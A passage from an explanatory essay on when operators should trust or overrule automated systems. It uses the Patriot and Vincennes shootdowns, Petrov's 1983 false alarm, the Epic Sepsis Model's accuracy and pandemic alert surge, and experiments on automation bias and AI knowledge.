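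The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalions and better software for identifying and classifying aircraft. Britain decided to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and to modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system's main actions, but Hawley accepts that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. Ding thinks the reforms do not fix the underlying problem of acquisition.

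Instructors also began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question the computer's classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But courses did not get much longer, and operators still moved on before they were fully proficient. He reports that the same kinds of incident still occurred when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script and put crews in situations they had not trained for.

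## Operators who disbelieved their computers in 1983 and 1988

Distrusting the machine whenever a situation is new is not a reliable rule, because operators can make fatal mistakes by disbelieving accurate data as well as by believing false data. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed a false symbol on its screen. In 1983, a Soviet officer disbelieved a false report of American missiles, and many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes also faced a new situation in July 1988, but it acted on beliefs that contradicted its own ship's accurate data. It shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

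### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, a network of satellites that watched for American missile launches. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass a warning up the chain of command. Shortly after midnight the system reported a launch from the United States, and then four more. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov had a hunch that the warning was false and held to it as the number of reported launches rose.

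No missile had left the ground. The most likely cause of the alarm was sunlight, according to a later reconstruction by outside analysts. Early-warning satellites detect the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. Clouds also reflect infrared sunlight, but they usually scatter it in all directions. The designers had reduced this interference further by having the satellites view the missile fields at a shallow angle, through more air. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite Cosmos 1382 could line up so that clouds reflected many times more light than usual toward the satellite. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. If it is right, months without false alarms at other times of year were no evidence that the system would work properly in late September.

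Petrov later gave three reasons for doubting the warning. The main one was that it showed too few missiles, since he expected an American first strike to be a barrage that would cripple the country. He also distrusted the satellite technology, and the ground-based radars showed nothing unusual.

The radars could detect missiles only some minutes after a launch, so their empty screens were no evidence when the alarm sounded but became strong evidence while Petrov waited. His argument from the number of missiles rested on subject expertise, specifically his view of how the Americans would start a war. It would have failed if they had opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet commanders. His doubt about the satellites was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had finished deploying its early-warning system only a few years before and the system had a short track record. But the doubt was general.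 Nothing suggests that he knew of the sunlight problem, which the system's designers had not expected either.

There may also have been a technical reason to doubt a report of so few missiles. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system appeared able to detect a massive attack but was unreliable for detecting individual launches. However, he was assessing the system nearly twenty years later, and a system that misses launches is not necessarily prone to false alarms.

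Accounts agree on the date, the five reported missiles and Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. Their explanations of his reasons come from what he said years later, when he knew he had been right. For example, Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, relies on a 1999 Washington Post report.

The claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is much less certain. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says only that people credit his decision with this. If he had passed the warning on, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and within minutes the radars would have given them a reason to doubt it. Western observers widely assumed that Soviet leaders would launch on a warning alone, partly because their missiles were so vulnerable to attack, but this was only an assumption. The danger was still real. Podvig (2025) points out in *Soviet and Russian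 false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that thousands of Soviet warheads were ready for use at short notice.

### What Aegis recorded about Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that can track many aircraft at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight's route led towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the plane.

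The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and two of his superiors added their own comments. Much of the evidence concerns IFF replies, which come in several modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III.

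| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude when the first missile left | 12,950 feet and rising | 6,000 to 10,000 feet; several said it was falling |
| Speed when the first missile left | 385 knots | about 445 knots |
| Type of aircraft | No measurement | F-14 fighter |

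The radar could not show the operators how big an aircraft was. The crew entered the labels on the screens. One operator marked the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast, and another later tagged it as an F-14 on the large display.

The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a real signal. A sailor had pointed a separate IFF device at the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas. The device picked up replies from a fixed area instead of following the aircraft, and he left it set to that area for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so the device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. It showed code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and the report spread through the control room.

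Members of the crew did try to check the aircraft's identity. One recalled querying it again after the announcement and getting only Mode III. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how an officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published timetable. The sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Another officer told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew also sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the emergency channel. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for.

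### Why the crew thought the aircraft was descending

In the last moments before the launch, the sailor responsible for passing on tracking information called out that the aircraft was losing altitude. The large displays Rogers was watching could not show altitude. Individual consoles showed it as a number, without indicating whether it was rising or falling. Ding reports in *Machine Failing* that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had fought in the 1970s for a display of the rate of change. Without one, operators had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Rogers's adviser on air threats had the altitude on his console but relied on the sailor's reports. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

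Nobody has settled why the sailor called out a descent. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that under stress he distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty also thought he might have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two himself. Ding writes that later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

He also describes a possible mix-up of track numbers. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number used for it by USS Sides, a frigate working with the Vincennes. It reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for 4474 would then have received the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But someone could still have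 used the old number, and his own timeline shows an operator doing so about two minutes before the launch. The operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. Its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 that the ship later reported for the airliner. This makes the mix-up more plausible, though a match in one figure could be a coincidence.

### The claim that Aegis identified an airliner

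In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias, and cite the 2024 Georgetown study of automation bias, which Kahn co-wrote. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* gave a weaker version of this account in 1988, reporting from leaked findings that sailors had misread accurate radar data.

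The Navy's investigation supports only the weaker version. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. He added that the sensor data did not clearly rule out an F-14. The data showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use. This is typical of an airliner but does not rule out a fighter, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civilian routes. The data did contradict the crew's belief that the aircraft was sending a Mode II signal and losing altitude.

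Algorithm aversion is therefore a poor description of what happened. Aegis gave the crew no advice to reject, and the sailors who reported a descending F-14 seem to have believed they were passing on what their instruments showed. They also put too much trust in the IFF device, which had picked up the wrong aircraft.

The U.S. Department of Defense report contains three opinions on whether an accurate reading would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his system. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been decisive. Crowe disagreed, arguing that even without the F-14 label, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for him and did not answer warnings. All three were judging their own service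 or command, and Crowe's view was the most favorable to the captain.

The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, had much of the same information. Some of its sailors saw the aircraft climbing and took it for an Iranian passenger flight. The Sides's captain decided that it was no threat, a decision made easier because the aircraft was not going to pass close to his ship. But he also considered how little an F-14 could do against a ship, which would have been useful to consider aboard the Vincennes even if the aircraft had been an F-14. Fogarty found no record of an F-14 bombing a ship, and noted that one carrying ordinary bombs would have to come within two nautical miles. Rogers, however, believed that Iranian F-14s could carry anti-ship missiles.

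### What the operators expected and could check

Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both judged what they saw against what they expected. Petrov expected hundreds of missiles, so a report of five made him suspicious. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the resulting tension could easily have made an attack seem more likely to him. On the Vincennes, intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The false signal was consistent with both, so it raised little suspicion.

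The crew had some basis for their expectations. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. But ships challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so the challenges underrepresented airliners. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the region. Crews rarely had to deal with an airliner that looked like a threat, and exercises had not prepared them well for one. The Vincennes had missed two of the usual exercises for ships bound for the Gulf because it left in a hurry. Ding cites a General Accounting Office finding that crews in tests of Aegis could guess the direction, timing and type of attack in advance.

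When the alarm sounded, Petrov could not check it independently until a few minutes later. The Vincennes crew could have checked the aircraft's altitude immediately by looking at a console twice, a few seconds apart. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. A jammed gun had forced the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and equipment across the control room. Rogers decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

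### Why distrust is not a safe default

A rule to distrust the machine in new situations would have helped Petrov. The Vincennes had never been in combat before that day, so the same rule would have given its crew a reason to ignore the altitude readings, which were correct. The rule also does not specify which reading to doubt. Doubting the IFF device would have helped the crew, because the F-14 identification depended on it.

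Distrust also favored different actions in the two cases. If Petrov set the satellite report aside, he had no reason to act, and doing nothing was safe as long as the report was false. If it had been true, Soviet leaders would have lost some of their few minutes of warning. If Rogers had set aside everything Aegis showed him, he would still have had an unidentified aircraft approaching and orders that made him responsible for defending his ship, so on Crowe's reasoning he would have fired anyway. An operator who discards a system's information does what she would have done without it, which may be more dangerous than following the system.

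These two incidents cannot show how often overruling a system succeeds. Even if both were clear cases of overruling and had been picked at random, one success in two would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. They were not picked at random, because they are famous for how much was at stake. Operators who correctly dismiss a false alarm on an ordinary night, or wrongly dismiss a true one and are lucky, rarely become known outside their unit. Measuring the rate requires experiments in which researchers decide in advance when the system's advice will be wrong.

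## A hospital sepsis alarm before and during the Covid-19 pandemic

A hospital alarm leaves far more evidence than the Patriot, Oko and Aegis cases, which each involved a few decisions, because it produces thousands of alerts a year and patients' records later show who was ill. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Researchers found its warnings much less accurate than its developer had reported. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the number of alerts also rose so sharply that one hospital switched them off. Nurses noticed the rise within weeks, but researchers had to study 38,455 hospital stays to measure the accuracy.

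### From a patient's record to an alert

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body responds abnormally to an infection. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) notes that its clinical signs also occur in other conditions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan physician who co-wrote much of the research on the Epic model, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards, but often not while it is developing.

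Epic Systems sells the electronic records that more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built its first sepsis model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item from a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100:

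score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is an item such as a vital sign or an order for antibiotics, and each w is that item's weight. The computer recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Singh describes the score in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours.

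Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, chose 6 for its inpatients. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 would not develop sepsis in the next six hours. A hospital that sets such a low threshold accepts many false alarms to catch more cases.

When a patient's score reaches the threshold, an alert prompts a nurse or doctor to consider sepsis treatment. A member of the sepsis committee at Saint Louis University Hospital told CAP Today that staff there probably responded to 50 to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes.

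### Accuracy at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays. Scaled to 1,000 admissions and rounded, the results at a threshold of 6 were:

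| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who had an alert, which was 22 of 66, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who had no alert, which was 775 of 934, or 83%. A nurse who receives an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It was 22 of 181, or 12%, so she would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

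The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis, was 95%. Among all patients, 93% did not have sepsis, and the absence of an alert lowered a patient's chance of having it only from 6.6% to 5.4%. A doctor who took the absence of an alert as a sign that her patient was safe would have risked an omission error.

These four figures depend on the threshold. To judge the scores themselves, researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives a higher range, 0.76 to 0.83, from Epic's internal documents.

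An alert is most useful when staff have not already acted. Of the patients with sepsis who had an alert, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. That is about five per 1,000 admissions, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. The 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis, so the model must have identified more than 7% of those whom clinicians had missed. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, mistakenly gives 7% as the share of missed patients that the model identified.

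### More alerts from fewer patients

All of those patients left hospital before the pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts issued in four American health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020 (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They lined up the hospitals by the date of the first Covid-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

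| Week beginning, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the week that began three weeks before the first case and the week that began three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer patients at low risk of sepsis. This explains only part of the increase in the share of patients with an alert. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the earlier 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would make a share of only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the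 patients who were in hospital.

More than a quarter of patients in hospital with Covid-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. A serious viral infection can cause the same fever, rapid breathing and organ failure as the bacterial infections that hospitals' sepsis routines are designed to treat. The model's weights came from data from patients treated from 2013 to 2015, before Covid-19 appeared.

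As an invented example, suppose that 10 out of 100 patients with a certain set of readings used to develop bacterial sepsis, so the model gives anyone with those readings a score of 10. Then 200 Covid-19 patients arrive with the same readings, and only two of them develop bacterial sepsis. The risk for the whole group falls to 12 in 300, or 4%, which is below the alert threshold of 6. But because the formula is fixed, the score is still 10, and all 300 patients trigger alerts.

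Michigan Medicine switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. In the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh, who chaired the committee that decided to switch the alerts off, co-wrote both the letter and the 24-hospital study. In the study, he and his colleagues say only that such a change could have caused the increase.

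The caution is justified because the 24-hospital study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Some may have been correct but of little use. The general definition of sepsis requires an infection, which need not be bacterial, so a patient with organ failure from Covid-19 could meet it. Antibiotics, a central part of the usual response to an alert, do not work against viruses.

### What nurses and a monitoring team could see

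Singh says that nurses at Michigan Medicine reported a large rise in alerts, to a level that felt untenable, and that their reports led to the pause. Based on the shares in the 24-hospital study, a nurse looking after five average patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to one a day. Nurses could also see their patients, and a nurse who knew that a man had tested positive for Covid-19 had an explanation for his fever that the model's weights could not reflect.

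She could not see whether other wards had the same problem. She also could not easily tell that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, because staff encounter missed cases one at a time and without an alert. A clinician who sees a few wrong alerts in a week also has too small a sample to estimate how accurate the alerts are. Bedside staff were in a good position to notice a sudden change, but not to notice that a model had been inaccurate from the start.

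A team with access to the whole hospital's data could count alerts, divide them by the number of patients and later match them to diagnoses. In the week beginning seven days after the first case, the 24 hospitals had slightly fewer alerts per day than before the pandemic, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 11%. A team that watched only the number of alerts would have had little reason for concern until the following week. The team could not have told from either figure whether the alerts were wrong, because sicker patients should trigger more of them. To find out, it would have had to wait for outcomes or ask the people treating the patients.

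Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to report when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgement, or when an unexpected event may have affected the model. They want the committee to track accuracy, make reporting easy and tell clinicians what it did about their reports. They also suggest running a model silently in a new setting before anyone acts on its predictions. At Michigan, the reporting channel worked quickly when alerts rose, but the study of the accuracy of the 2018 and 2019 scores did not appear until June 2021, more than a year after the pause.

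The model was proprietary, which limited what outsiders could check. The 2021 validation paper criticized the confidential documents on the model's performance, which had not been peer reviewed and might not match its performance in practice. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read its accuracy figures and training details on a company website. If so, Michigan's committee could have seen the formula, though Epic's reply mentions administrators, not nurses. Nurses would have benefited from knowing that antibiotic orders were an input to the score, because they could then have discounted an alert that followed such an order.

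However, neither group could have worked out the model's accuracy on Michigan's patients from the formula. Measuring accuracy required comparing the model's scores with patients' outcomes, and the hospital had both. Secrecy was a greater obstacle for independent researchers who wanted to compare hospitals, and for hospitals deciding whether to believe the company's figures before they had any of their own.

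### Epic's reply and the timing of sepsis

Epic objected that the 2021 validation used a low threshold, 6, which suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag more possible cases, and that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics if staff had been using it in real time.

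The threshold argument is only partly right. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more than the two-thirds of cases already missed. It could not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, since they amount to more than one every two days over the study period. Whether they justify the other alerts depends on how much time each alert takes and on whether staff would have acted sooner, which the study did not test.

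The AUCs differ partly because Epic and Singh's team measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss cases, so the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a definition closer to official American ones and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh still said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis".

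Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the score jumps at 10:15 and triggers an alert, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 11:00. The alert was 45 minutes early by the formal criteria, but it came 15 minutes after the doctor suspected sepsis and gave her no new information. If she took it as independent confirmation, she would be counting her own suspicion twice. Operators could easily have made the same mistake with the Tornado's missing IFF reply.

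There is good evidence that this happened on a large scale. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes an evaluation of 77,000 adults in which the model looked accurate mainly after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. HealthITAnalytics reports that accuracy was about 53% when the model used only data from before a blood culture was ordered. Dutta and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.47 from the same research for predictions before treatment began, and both figures are close to chance.

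No neutral standard can settle the dispute completely. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study at three hospitals in which reviewers who read the same charts agreed on when sepsis began in only 36% of cases. The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis cases are identified. Cull and colleagues (2023) used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model, compared with 0.63 at Michigan, although they also studied different patients.

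### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that did not exist when Epic developed the original model. The new model combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients.

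Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version locally. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. Counting only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the new version's range slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13 to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the old.

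In practical terms, the improvement was smallest at Michigan, where the earlier criticism had come from. Based on the figures there, the new version would flag about 25 patients with sepsis and about 163 without sepsis per 1,000 encounters, slightly more false alarms than the 159 in 2018 and 2019. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions and mixes of patients. The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

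The same score meant different things in different places. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A doctor who moved between them and kept her old idea of a high score would misjudge her patients, even though the software has the same name. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

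Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy silently at Mass General Brigham in 2024, so that alerts could not influence treatment. Among the same 198,494 encounters, three standard definitions of sepsis gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. The model worked best in emergency departments and worst in intensive care, where nearly everyone is at high risk. Under Sepsis-3, the definition the researchers had used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. They nonetheless conclude that performance did not fall significantly when they used only predictions from before clinicians recognised sepsis.

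Results also depend on whether an evaluation counts patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Tufts hospitals in Massachusetts, reports both for a copy of the model without local training. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences. In a simulation, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms silenced useful later alerts. The evaluations with local training found AUCs above 0.8 for individual predictions at most sites, so the Tufts figures may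 not apply to hospitals that retrain the model.

None of these evaluations tested whether the revised model saves lives. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after their hospital introduced alerts from the original model. Dutta and colleagues distrust that result because greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no patient benefited.

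In 2026 Epic told TechTarget that a critical review of its tools had relied largely on studies of first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new version, but many hospitals have not switched. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model and more than 100 organisations still had the original. None of these studies tested the new model during a change like that of spring 2020. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in its performance over five and a half months, but their data, like those from Tufts and the four health systems, date from after the first waves of Covid-19.

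## Experiments on aircraft identification and knowledge of AI

The hospital studies measured how often a sepsis alarm was right, but did not show what doctors or nurses do when a system wrongly contradicts their judgement. To study this, experimenters record people's answers before and after giving them advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Researchers have done this twice with a military task, telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and both times also measured participants' knowledge of AI.

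### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports on 9,016 adults whom polling companies surveyed in 2022 in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They then did five untimed practice rounds and were told after each one whether they had been right.

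Participants then completed ten test rounds. In each, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and identify it as friendly or enemy. A "team member" then usually offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether its answer was right. They also varied whether they introduced it as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. This produced eight kinds of advice, and a ninth condition had no advice. In the last five rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't fully check the advice against the picture.

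All nine conditions appear to have been equally likely, judging by the numbers of rounds. If so, the advice was right half the time, no better than chance, and the "extensively tested" AI was no more accurate than the one still in testing. The participants did not know this. They had no track record for the AI, only a sentence about its testing, so the experiment measures how people respond to a description of a system.

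Most of them were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%.

### The AI background index

Horowitz and Kahn combined three measures into an "AI background index" that runs from 0 to 1. Knowledge has a weight of one fifth and is the score on two quiz questions. One of them asks participants to pick the types of AI from a list of similar-sounding options, and the correct answer is "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning". Familiarity has a weight of two fifths and measures exposure to AI as a topic, from never having heard of it to working in AI research. Experience also has a weight of two fifths and covers programming and the use of products such as translation apps, including whether the participant recognised them as AI.

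The index is therefore a broad, mostly self-reported measure of AI knowledge. Its "familiarity" does not include familiarity with the experiment's adviser, which nobody had used before.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no AI background to distrust the AI, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. Their main measure was switching, which means changing the first answer after seeing the advice. With other characteristics held at their averages, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was:

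| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four rows rise and then fall, as the theory predicts. The first row comes from an equation in which p is the chance of switching, b is the index and c stands for everything else:

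ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + 1.289b − 1.547b²

If c is set so that p is 20% when b is 0, then p peaks at 25% when b is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. It falls to 16% only when b is 1, which is an extrapolation because the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. For that score, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for someone with no AI background.

Few participants were on the falling side of this curve. Three quarters scored below about 0.31, where the equation still predicts more switching as the index rises. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near an index of 0.2, and decline after about 0.31, which fits the theory better. But a curve of this form must eventually turn down if it bends at all, so it cannot distinguish a real decline among experts from a rise that levels off.

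### Is a little knowledge dangerous?

Switching is not itself an error, so these results do not show that a little knowledge of AI makes operators dangerous. Half of the advice was correct, and a participant who changed a wrong answer to a right one used the AI well. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of all rounds. If participants rarely abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed, a switching rate of 25% means that even those at the peak of the curve switched in only about half of the disagreements. They were barely better than chance at the task, and many had just read that the AI was extensively tested, so given what they knew, they could reasonably have switched more often.

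The switching rate also can't show who was over-relying, because someone who follows only correct advice could have the same rate as someone who follows only wrong advice.

Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence on accuracy. Of the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, they calculated the share that were improvements. Among people who had scored below 60% in practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This supports the value of AI knowledge better than the switching curve does, because it separates good switches from bad ones. But it doesn't measure how often people wrongly kept their first answer, and participants with a strong AI background may simply have paid more attention to the pictures.

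The evidence about real expertise is the weakest. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the researchers gave knowledge the smallest weight in the index. High scorers were largely people who reported a lot of exposure to AI, and some of them may have known little about how it fails. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with different scores differed in other ways too. They fitted the curves only to rounds with AI advice, and people with a moderate AI background might have been just as ready to switch on a human analyst's advice.

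Participants who were less skilled at the task switched their answers more often. Those who got all five practice rounds wrong switched in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The most accurate participants switched in about 20% of rounds when the AI was described as "extensively tested" and 16% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the least accurate participants.

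### Cadets at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They had emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The two groups had almost the same average age, but 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the survey group.

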